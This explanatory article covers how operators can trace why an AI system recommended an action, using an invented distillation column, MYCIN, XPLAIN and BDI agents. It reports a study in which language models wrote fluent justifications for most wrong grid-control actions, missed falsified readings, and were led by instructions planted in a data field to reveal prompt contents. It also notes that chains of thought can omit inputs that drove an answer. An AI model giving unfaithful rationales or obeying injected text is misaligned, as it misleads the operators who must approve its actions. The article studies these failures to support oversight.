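# Traceability of AI recommendations: explaining why a model proposed an action to the person who must approve it

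## What it means to trace a recommendation

A recommendation is an action that an AI system proposes and a person approves or rejects. Its traceability is the degree to which that person, or a later investigator, can follow it back to the step of the process it served, the objective it was meant to achieve and the inputs that led to it, and can check each link along the way. The subject draws on software logging, neural network research, law and the philosophy of action.

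Many organisations already use software to propose actions that people then decide whether to take. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail* describes hiring software that can interview candidates, summarise their answers and score them before a recruiter chooses who goes forward. The recruiter often works from a summary or short list that the software produced rather than from the interviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that people keep the authority to decide because they review and approve actions before a system carries them out.

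### The parts of the workflow

An organisation writes a procedure and divides it into numbered stages, called process steps. For each step, the organisation, not the model, sets an objective, which is what the step should achieve, together with the limits it must respect. At some step an AI system makes a recommendation, and the operator, who is in charge of the decision, accepts, changes or rejects it.

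Commercial software for AI systems offers much the same choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the company LangChain in which a person can approve, edit or reject each call that an AI system makes to outside software. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation, or a mode that hands control to the operator, who can change the parameters or add context before anything runs.

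The AI system in such a workflow is now often built around a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to text with text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can read information, call software tools and propose or take actions. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a database and the item it needs. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. Because every request and result passes through this software, the software can store them. The stored record of one run is called a trace, and it contains the inputs, tool calls, outputs, stated reasoning and approvals in chronological order.

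Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. It helps them with hard problems by letting them split a task into smaller steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says in its glossary that a chain of thought can indicate how the model arrived at its answer. It may not always do so, because the model writes the chain of thought itself.

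### An invented distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam supplies the heat, and more steam gives a purer product and a larger energy bill. In this invented example, the impurity left in the product depends on steam alone:

impurity (%) = 2.3 − 0.15 × steam (tonnes per hour)

The plant is using 13.0 tonnes of steam per hour (t/h), so the impurity is 2.3 − 1.95 = 0.35%. The feed, the mixture that enters the column, has just changed, and the operator has reached step 7 of the procedure, "return to normal operation after a feed change". The objective of step 7 is to use the least steam that keeps impurity at or below 0.5%.

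An AI assistant recommends cutting steam to 12.0 t/h. It has four inputs:

- the procedure;
- the objective of step 7;
- a reading from the analyser, the instrument that measures impurity in the product;
- a shift note in which a colleague wrote that management wants the plant to use less steam this week.

At 12.0 t/h the formula gives an impurity of 2.3 − 1.80 = 0.50%, so any further cut would exceed the limit of 0.50%. The recommendation is therefore correct for the objective as the plant wrote it. The operator may still prefer 12.5 t/h, which would hold impurity at 0.425% and leave some room for error, or may reject the recommendation and stay at 13.0 t/h.

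The operator cannot tell from the number how the assistant reached it. The objective leads to 12.0 t/h, but the shift note also favours less steam, so an assistant that relied mainly on the note could have reached the same figure by chance.

### Four questions

An operator who wants to check the recommendation, rather than simply trust it, needs answers to four questions:

1. Which process step was the assistant carrying out?
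2. Which objective did the recommendation serve?
3. Which inputs drove the choice?
4. What would have changed it?

The step matters because the same action can be right at one point in a procedure and wrong at another. In the invented plant, step 7 is meant to save steam. During start-up, or while the column is still unsettled, the procedure might call for extra steam, and the same cut to 12.0 t/h would be a mistake.

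An operator who knows the assistant's objective knows what to expect next time. A single good recommendation is compatible with either the objective of step 7 or the shift note's "less steam this week". The objective of step 7 contains an impurity limit, so an assistant pursuing it will stop at 12.0 t/h. The shift note has no such limit, so an assistant pursuing it might recommend 11.5 t/h tomorrow, which would put impurity at 0.575%.

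The operator needs to separate the inputs that the assistant received from those that affected the result. An agent may receive ten documents and depend on one. In the invented example, the assistant received all four inputs, but the shift note may have had no effect on the result.

Asking what would have changed the recommendation lets the operator apply knowledge that the assistant lacked. If the limit had been 0.35% instead of 0.5%, the lowest permissible steam flow would have been 13.0 t/h, and a sound recommendation would have been to change nothing. An operator who knows that today's batch is for a customer with a stricter specification can then see that the advice no longer applies. What would have changed the recommendation can be worked out on paper if it came from a formula, but with a language model someone generally has to run a counterfactual test, which means changing one input,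 running the model again and checking whether the output changes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "algorithmic transparency" to include which features of an input affected an output and what the system would have decided under different circumstances. The definition does not mention the process step or the organisation's objective, and an operator needs both to judge whether the action belongs where the assistant proposed it.

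### A record, a cause and a good reason

People often confuse a record of what happened, a cause of the action, and a good reason for it. Each can exist without the others, and each requires a different kind of evidence to establish.

A record establishes that events took place. TechTarget, writing for business readers, distinguishes an audit trail from a decision trail. An audit trail covers what happened, when, who did it and whether someone approved it. A decision trail adds the evidence that was available, what the AI system did with it, what the reviewer saw, which rule applied and who owned the final decision. The list is sensible, but it is an editor's proposal, not a tested standard. Even a complete decision trail would not show what caused the recommendation, because it contains nothing about what would have happened if one of the inputs had been missing. The order of events does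 not show this either, because the assistant may have read the shift note just before making its recommendation and still have ignored it.

A cause of an action made a difference to it, while a good reason counts in favour of the action whether or not it had any influence. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction for human conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the person took to favour it and acted on, and from explanatory reasons, which explain the action without necessarily justifying it. For example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it, since she was faithful.

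The reverse also happens, and it is closer to the column. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. There is a good reason to do so, because the tax will help to reduce child obesity, but the government acts at least partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The tax may be justified all the same. Someone who wanted to predict the government's next decision would do better to know about the shares. The shift note could stand in the same relation to the 12.0 t/h recommendation: the objective justifies the cut, while the note may have caused it. (The comparison needs no assumption that a language model has motives. It is enough that some inputs change its output and others do not.)

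A sensor reading can cause a recommendation without justifying it if the reading is false. Suppose, in a variant of the invented example, that the new feed is dirtier than the formula assumes and the real impurity at 13.0 t/h is already 0.50%, but the analyser is stuck at the old value of 0.35%. The assistant accepts this reading and recommends cutting steam by 1.0 t/h. The cut adds 0.15 percentage points, so the product leaves the column at 0.65%, well over the limit. The trace would contain the reading that caused the recommendation, even though there was no good reason to cut steam.

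It is less clear whether the assistant made a mistake in that case, and philosophers disagree about the human equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Bernard Williams's example of a man who orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. On the "objectivist" view, he has no reason to drink it because only the facts count, while on the "perspectivist" view he does have a reason because his belief is false but reasonable. An investigator at the plant does not have to choose between these views, but does need to distinguish the finding that the action was wrong given the true state of the column from the finding that it was reasonable given the information the assistant had. Together, these findings point to a faulty analyser, which would need a different repair from an assistant that had ignored a correct reading.

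The field's vocabulary can blur these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues separate auditability, which concerns whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, which concerns whether people can understand them. They also cite the US standards body NIST, which defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purpose. Under NIST's definitions, tying the steam cut to step 7 and its objective counts as interpretability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, uses interpretability to mean how well humans can understand a model's inner workings, which is closer to NIST's definition of explainability. An operator therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that its system is "interpretable" unless the supplier specifies which meaning it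 intends.

### Recorded, inferred and declared links

Tracing a recommendation means establishing links between inputs and actions, and how useful a link is depends on how someone obtained it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, sorts links by origin, and the three kinds below come from that scheme.

A recorded link is a connection that the surrounding software logged as it happened (the research literature calls it "instrumented"). In the invented plant, the software logs that it passed the analyser reading and the shift note to the assistant before the recommendation appeared. Anyone with access to the log can confirm this without asking the model. The log shows that the assistant received the note, but not whether the note influenced the recommendation.

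An inferred link is a connection that someone establishes afterwards, by a test, by human annotation or with the help of another model. For example, someone could run the assistant again without the shift note to see whether it still recommends 12.0 t/h. The result would be evidence for or against the note having caused the recommendation. A process engineer could also judge whether the objective and the reading together justify the cut, but that would show whether there was a good reason for the recommendation, not what caused it. Inferred links can be wrong, since tests have flaws and annotators disagree, but other people can examine and repeat the method used to establish them.

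A declared link rests only on what the model says about itself. Suppose the assistant writes, "I recommend 12.0 t/h because step 7 requires the least steam within the limit and the analyser shows room to cut." The sentence declares links to the objective and the reading, and omits the shift note. It may be entirely accurate, but its only source is the system whose recommendation the operator is trying to check.

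Wang and colleagues call declared links, the ones the model itself states, the weakest kind, and point to errors in both directions: a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. A citation can also fail because the source does not support the claim, even though it exists and the model read it. They apply the same caution to a chain of thought, which they treat as something the model produced and not as an observation of the computation behind the output. A longer or more careful explanation from the assistant would therefore only add more declared links. Storing the explanation in a log does not make them stronger evidence, because the log shows only that the assistant wrote the words. Wang and colleagues still consider such statements useful if whoever relies on them labels them as declared and checks them by re-running the system or by independent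 annotation.

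## Why "the model thought it was a good idea" is not enough

An operator often has to tell good recommendations from bad ones without being able to wait for the result. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), gives the example of a pulp mill's digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp. A change there can take several hours to show any effect, so the operator needs a way to judge it before approving it. "The model thought it was a good idea" doesn't help, because that is true of every change the model recommends, good or bad.

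### What operators ask

The project's researchers studied people who run power stations, paper mills and mineral processing plants, listed the questions these people needed answered, and tested prototypes with them. Operators ask why the model made its decision, how certain it is, whether the same thing has happened before, and what would need to change for the model to decide differently. The guidebook recommends letting operators explore how other actions would affect the process. For the invented distillation column, that would mean showing how 12.5 t/h of steam would affect the impurity, next to the effect of the recommended 12.0 t/h. The guidebook adds that operators need different explanations at different stages of the process.

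The explanation needed also varies with the person. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel et al., 2023) distinguishes a direct user, who may ask "why not?" because the system did not do what they expected, from a system engineer, who may ask "how?" to find a fault. For this reason, *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) draws on interviews with people in several roles at the chemical-industry company REHAU, held before the design of an assistance system for its operators was settled. Interviewees were asked about the needs of their colleagues and subordinates as well as their own.

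Some operators must also answer for the decision afterwards. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they must understand why an AI system made a decision, override it when necessary, and explain failures to tenants or regulators.

Technical explanations often don't answer these questions. A common method, feature attribution, gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, finds that such scores make sense to data scientists but rarely help people on the factory floor decide what to do. Its example is a system that monitors workers' fatigue and identifies maximum heart rate and the angular velocity of a chest sensor as the strongest predictors. In the EXPLAIN Project, however, operators at a power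 station rated feature attribution the most helpful part of a dashboard for detecting anomalies. There, the scores could guide a field operator to the location of the problem. The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether the scores answer a question the operator has.

### How much a stated reason should raise confidence

An explanation helps an operator tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if it tends to read differently when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the assistant at the column makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Before reading an explanation, the operator should be 90% confident in any given recommendation.

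If all 1,000 recommendations come with the statement that the model judged the action best, 900 are still right and 100 are still wrong, so reading the statement leaves the operator's confidence in each one at 90%.

Now suppose that the assistant writes a fluent rationale for 98% of the right recommendations and 88% of the wrong ones. Of the 970 recommendations with a fluent rationale, 882 are right and 88 are wrong. An operator who reads one should be about 91% confident that the recommendation is right (882 ÷ 970).

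A check works much better if it passes 98% of the right recommendations but only 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, it passes 882 right and 20 wrong, so a recommendation that passes has about a 98% chance of being right (882 ÷ 902).

| What the operator has | Right recommendations with it | Wrong recommendations with it | Confidence when it is present | Confidence when it is absent |
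|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model judged this best" | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% | (never absent) |
| A fluent rationale | 882 of 900 | 88 of 100 | 91% | 60% |
| A passed check | 882 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 98% | 18% |

The operator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the recommendation is right, then multiplies them by the share of right recommendations that pass divided by the share of wrong ones that pass. For the rationale, this ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1, and the odds become 10 to 1. For the check, it is 0.98 ÷ 0.20, or 4.9, and the odds become about 44 to 1. Both pass 98% of right recommendations, so the difference comes entirely from the share of wrong ones they pass. Training the assistant to write a good rationale for every right recommendation would hardly help, because confidence would still be only 900 ÷ 988, or 91%.

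In the earlier case of the stuck analyser, such a check could be a laboratory sample of the product. The assistant's rationale, that the analyser shows room to cut, would be the same if the instrument were working. The sample would expose the mistake by showing 0.50% instead of 0.35%.

A rationale can still help indirectly, by giving the operator something to check. "The analyser reads 0.35%, and the formula predicts 0.50% after the cut" contains a reading that the operator can compare with a sample and a calculation that anyone can repeat. The rationale helps only if the operator makes these checks, and an operator who just reads the sentence and finds it sensible should still be only about 91% confident.

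Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that one-sided explanations led people to accept more of a model's wrong answers (58%, against 54% without an explanation) as well as more of its right ones (74% against 60%).

### Reasons with no content

A fluent rationale may persuade people for reasons other than its content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this with 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter asked each of them for permission to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing, since everyone uses a copying machine to make copies. A third group heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter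 had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When it was large, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often comply out of habit when a request comes with something that looks like a reason, and start paying attention to its content when complying takes some effort.

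The evidence for this famous result is thin. Each of the small-favour groups had 15 or 16 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is the difference between 9 people and 14. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman combined the small and large favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The 12.5-point gain from an empty reason has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 11 points. Gelman concludes that the data are too noisy to support the effect, but he does not claim that it is false.

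*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more studies at copying machines. Two included the original requests, and neither reproduced the original result. People responded to the content of the reason, complying less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Folkes changed some of the wording and conditions, so this was only a partial replication. According to Gelman, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a more modest claim than the one popular books have drawn from their work.

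Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the copying machine idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described what the algorithm calculated and how certain it was. The app recommended a salad for lunch in every case.

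Four people in the group given real explanations and four in the group given empty ones chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did. The four who chose it after seeing empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. On a five-point scale, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones, but both groups that received explanations gave their scope and content a median rating of 4.

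With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results but did not test them statistically. All participants had a background in information technology, and the stakes were low. Choosing the salad was not clearly a mistake either, because the mother would put up with it if the alternatives set back her progress too much. The experiment's most useful lesson is that a study comparing a real explanation with no explanation cannot show whether the content or the mere presence of a reason made the difference. Eiband and colleagues suggest adding an empty explanation as a baseline.

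Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people believed a human had written them. It also reports that people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after receiving explanations they could act on than after empty ones. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that fewer people followed an AI system's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won when they were given plausible but unfaithful explanations of those guesses.

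The evidence gives some reason to suspect that empty reasons work best when a decision seems minor and routine. An operator's hundredth approval in a shift could easily feel that way, even if the action is not minor. But none of these experiments tested plant operators, and the evidence does not show that just any "because" will persuade them.

### A language model that explained a grid controller

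A language model's rationale is harder to dismiss than "because I have to make copies", since it refers to the actual readings and decision. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested whether such a rationale changes when the decision is wrong or the readings are false.

The researchers built a software agent that tracked electricity demand on the German grid and raised or lowered generation. The agent, which was not a language model, kept a numerical estimate of demand, corrected it with each new reading, and chose its next action by calculation. They trained it on data from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 200 hourly steps from 2019 and 2020.

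A separate language model then explained each action in one sentence. It received the agent's previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the forecast for the next hour, the gap between forecast and estimate, and the action. It did not receive the calculation the agent had used to choose the action. The explanation was therefore a guess at the agent's reasons, based on much the same information that an operator might have. The researchers used three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a version of Google's Gemini.

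#### Wrong actions

In one test, the researchers picked 20 wrong actions for each model. They called an action wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner had ranked an action in the other direction as better. They asked the language model to explain each action and told it that the agent had chosen the action deliberately.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each wrote a fluent justification in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. In one of these cases, demand was 49,840 megawatts (MW), the forecast was 50,210 MW, and the agent cut generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was "anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". Nothing in the prompt supported this explanation, since the forecast was above current demand and the prompt gave no figure for current generation. Demand then rose to 50,920 MW. Raval and colleagues write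 that the explanations got the figures and the direction of the forecast right and went wrong only in judging the action, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

Together, the three models justified 51 of 60 wrong actions (85%). If a model justified wrong actions at that rate and justified every right one, an operator who was 90% confident that an action was right should be about 91% confident after seeing a justification, much as in the invented calculation.

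#### False readings

In another test, the researchers added 600 MW to every demand reading for ten steps in a row. The false readings raised the agent's demand estimate by up to 490 MW, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The three language models wrote 30 explanations during this period, none of which noted a discrepancy, called a reading suspicious or recommended a check. At the last step, GPT-4o described an increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", although the reading included 600 MW of false demand.

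This resembles the stuck analyser at the column, where an explanation based on a false reading also sounds normal. It is less clear that the language models could have done better. The agent's average error was already 403 MW before the researchers interfered, and each prompt covered only one step, so the models could not see how the readings had changed over time. Raval and colleagues did not test larger errors or compare the language models with a simple statistical alarm. They accept that 490 MW may have been too small for any sensible detector to catch.

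They also planted instructions in a text field that accompanied the readings. This got all three models to reveal information from elsewhere in the prompt. They present it as their weakest result because they did not report how many attempts they made.

#### What the study can support

The wording of the prompt limits the main result. Raval and colleagues asked the model to "explain why the agent chose" the action, which presupposes a good reason, and told it to focus on practical implications, "not the math". They regard this wording as realistic but call their rates upper bounds. They did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. The samples are also small. For 16 cases out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. All the cases came from about eight days of data. The researchers did not record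 exactly how they selected them, and they wrote down their formal definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Raval and colleagues propose several remedies, such as asking the model to assess the action rather than explain it, or to compare the action with the next-best one, but they tested none of these. They also did not show the explanations to operators, so the study does not establish that anyone would have believed them.

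Within those limits, the study shows that a language model can give a convincing reason for a wrong action when asked. An explanation can also be incomplete when it comes from the model that made the recommendation rather than from an outside narrator. Researchers have found that a chain of thought can leave out an input that changed the answer.

### When accuracy matters more than explanation

If explanations are so unreliable, operators might do better to ignore them and ask only how often the system is right. The philosopher Alex John London defends a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. He argues that when people only partly understand causes, as in much of medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify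 its accuracy by experiment.

The calculation above partly supports him. An assistant that gives no reasons but has been right in 98% of comparable cases deserves as much confidence as the 90% assistant whose recommendation has passed the good check, and far more than the 90% assistant with a fluent rationale. Even the EXPLAIN Project, which studied explanation, advises companies to consider explainability after achieving solid performance.

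The accuracy figure depends on which cases count as "comparable". Suppose that 900 of the assistant's 1,000 recommendations concern routine running and 100 follow a change of feed. If it is right in 95% of the routine cases (855) and 45% of the others (45), its overall accuracy is 90%. But the operator reaches step 7 only after a feed change, when the assistant is wrong 55% of the time.

London could fairly reply that the plant should measure accuracy after feed changes separately. The plant should do this if it has enough feed changes to count and a record of which process step each recommendation served. It also has to score the recommendations against the right objective, since a cut to 11.5 t/h would count as a success if the only aim were to save steam. But dividing the cases more finely leaves fewer in each group, and eventually the operator faces one with no useful precedent, such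 as a stuck analyser or a customer with a stricter limit. The operator can't tell from an average whether today's recommendation is one of the failures, and an average is little help to a facility manager who has to tell a regulator why the heating failed on a particular night.

London's argument works best for decisions that recur often under stable conditions, where someone measures the outcome promptly and a mistake is easy to reverse. Small steam adjustments during steady running could meet that description if a second analyser confirmed the result within minutes. A good track record and an alarm may then be all the operator needs. When the column processes a feed for the first time, the model has no track record with that feed, so the operator has to check the objective and the readings behind the recommendation.

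## Recommendations computed from explicit goals

An operator can check a goal most easily when it is written into the software and used to calculate the recommendation. A record of the calculation then accurately explains the recommendation, because it contains the goal and inputs that produced it. If a language model merely names a goal in its answer, the operator cannot be sure that the goal produced the recommendation. A calculated recommendation can still be bad if the software has a wrong rule, a wrong model of the plant or an incomplete goal.

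### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, helped doctors identify the organism behind an infection and choose a treatment. It used rules supplied by experts. Each rule linked findings to a conclusion, usually with a number for the strength of the evidence. To reach a goal, such as identifying the organism, the program looked up the relevant rules and checked their conditions. If a condition was unknown, determining it became a new goal, which the program pursued by applying more rules or prompting the doctor for the information.

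MYCIN built a "history tree" of its goals as it ran. Under each goal, it recorded the question it had asked or the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. The links in its explanations therefore came from this record.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions are already met: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8, where 1.0 is definite) that the organism belongs to the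 family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one level and explains that Rule 3 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

The HOW command goes down the tree. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program prints the rule it used and the strength of the evidence on each side. When the doctor asks the same about the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. The doctor can thus follow the reasoning from the main goal to a fact he or she typed in. MYCIN can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion, by listing what stopped the rules that would have led to it.

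An operator at the distillation column wants much the same information. WHY shows the goal, HOW shows the inputs, and the printed rule contains the conditions its conclusion depends on.

### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey, who had worked on these explanations, later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He found that the explanations helped students surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, traces the problem to what the experts had left out when they wrote the rules.

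One of MYCIN's rules prohibited prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition, so MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was sound. The reason matters in unusual cases, because a doctor who knows that the danger is to the teeth can judge whether a severe infection justifies an exception. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give another example: the rule that led MYCIN to combine carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic omitted the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

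The order of the program's questions also had reasons that the rules didn't state, or no reason at all. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because the experts assumed that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN treated the age condition like any other piece of medical evidence. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it often asked one question before another because one rule had a lower number.

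According to Clancey, even the number for strength of evidence in a causal rule generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. A doctor who followed the trace to such a number could not separate the program's estimate of the facts from its objective.

Clancey proposed storing three more kinds of knowledge with each rule, and illustrated them with a rule that linked steroid treatment to certain bacteria. "Support" is the causal explanation that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can start an infection. "Structure" classifies steroid treatment as one of the conditions that weaken a patient's defences. "Strategy" is the reason a doctor would consider those conditions at that point in the diagnosis.

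Collecting this knowledge is hard. Doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting reasoning they had used. Explanations also have no natural stopping point: one for the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. And an explanation can be helpful without being true. Biologists have discredited the idea that "bacteria eat glucose," but it still helps medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis.

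Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, described such reasons as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct.

### Keeping the design rationale

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) explains that programs lacked the reasons for their steps because they ran well without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The designers had done the reasoning while writing the program, and none of it remained in the code.

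Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In 1979 he watched medical students and fellows use it and answered their questions. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could describe how it calculated a dose, but it did not contain the medical reason for the reduction.

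His remedy was XPLAIN, software that writes the advisory program. It starts with an abstract goal and divides it into smaller ones until it has working code. It draws on two separate stores of knowledge. The "domain model" contains facts, for example that low blood potassium and digitalis each make a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat more likely. The "domain principles" contain methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. XPLAIN records how it combined these facts and methods to produce the code, and uses the record to justify what the finished program does.

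Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program in this way and judged its explanations better than the old ones. The new version still could not answer some of users' questions. One user did not know how to respond to a prompt about whether kidney function was "stable", because the patient's was abnormal but steady. XPLAIN could not detect when a user interpreted a word differently from how the program used it.

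In the invented plant, the objective of step 7 limits impurity to 0.5% but doesn't include the reason, which is the kind of gap XPLAIN was meant to fill. If the limit comes from one customer's contract, the operator could ask for a looser one when making a batch for another customer. But if a higher impurity corrodes equipment later in the process, the limit has to stay. The engineers could record the reason in a sentence when they set the limit, but doing this for a whole plant would take far more work, and any mistake in the stored facts would reappear in the explanations.

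### Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions

Another family of programs, belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, organises its data in terms people use for their own conduct. A belief is a statement the program currently treats as true, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the program has adopted. Each plan has a goal that triggers it, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a list of actions or smaller goals. These psychological terms are labels for stored items, which anyone with access to the program can inspect.

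Suppose a BDI agent at the invented column has two plans for step 7. "Cut steam" applies if the column has settled and the impurity is below 0.5%, and "wait" applies if the column has not settled. When the agent recommends a cut, the operator can trace the action to the plan "cut steam", the plan to the goal of step 7, and the choice of plan to the agent's beliefs that the column has settled and that the analyser reads 0.35%. Neither plan's condition uses the shift note, so if nothing else in the program uses it, the note cannot have affected the choice.

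#### Explaining a choice between plans

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, defines an algorithm that assembles such explanations. In its example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen has bad free coffee, but the machine needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has good free coffee in her office if she is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. The agent's goals form a tree, with "get coffee" at the top, the three options below it and the actions for each option at the bottom.

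To explain an action, the algorithm collects:

- the condition that made the chosen option possible;
- the conditions that ruled out other options;
- the preferences that decided between the options that remained;
- the goal that the action served;
- any later action that depended on it;
- any option that the agent had already tried without success.

If asked why it paid at the shop, the agent would reply that it had money, that the shop's coffee was the best and quality mattered most, that it had to pay to get the coffee, and that it wanted coffee from the shop.

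The researchers asked 109 people, recruited online, to rank five explanations of what the agent had done. Participants ranked explanations that included specific preferences above those that gave only beliefs, or only beliefs and a goal. In a second survey, about a software assistant, people again favoured explanations with preferences, but not those that added the later action a step had made possible.

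Both surveys measured what people liked to read, which may differ from what helps them. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations users considered good were not necessarily helpful. An operator might dislike hearing about later actions on an ordinary day but need that information when deciding whether to skip a step.

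#### Finding where the operator and the agent disagree

A full explanation can hide the one fact the operator did not know. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) therefore has the human and the agent compare their versions of events until they find a difference. In one example, a planetary rover has stopped halfway to its sampling site. The human asks why it did not move on at time 17. The rover asks why it should have, and the human names a plan with three conditions: the rover was at the halfway point, it had the goal of moving on, and the terrain was safe. They agree that the first two were met. The human believed the terrain had been safe since time 6, but the rover had detected at time 15 that it no longer was.

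The difference can also lie in the agent's priorities. In another example, a robot inspects storage barrels when the human side expected it to inspect a wall. Both inspections were due and both plans applied. The dialogue ends with the discovery that the robot's program ranked the barrels above the wall, the opposite of the human side's ranking.

Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends. They also prove that if the two sides differ over an action, some dialogue will lead to an observation, a plan or a priority on which they differ. The proofs assume that both sides reason without error from the information they have, which people do not always do. The researchers generated both sides of the examples with software, so no person took part.

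A dialogue has to stop when it reaches an observation, because the agent has no further reason to give for a sensor reading. With the stuck analyser at the column, the dialogue would end at the false reading, so the operator would know which instrument to check.

#### Working from the execution trace

An agent may perform the same action many times for different reasons. The goal tree in the coffee example contains no times, so it cannot distinguish these occasions. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by computing explanations from a trace in which every belief, selected plan and action is timestamped. Each part of an explanation is a goal, a belief or a preference between plans, with the time it contributed.

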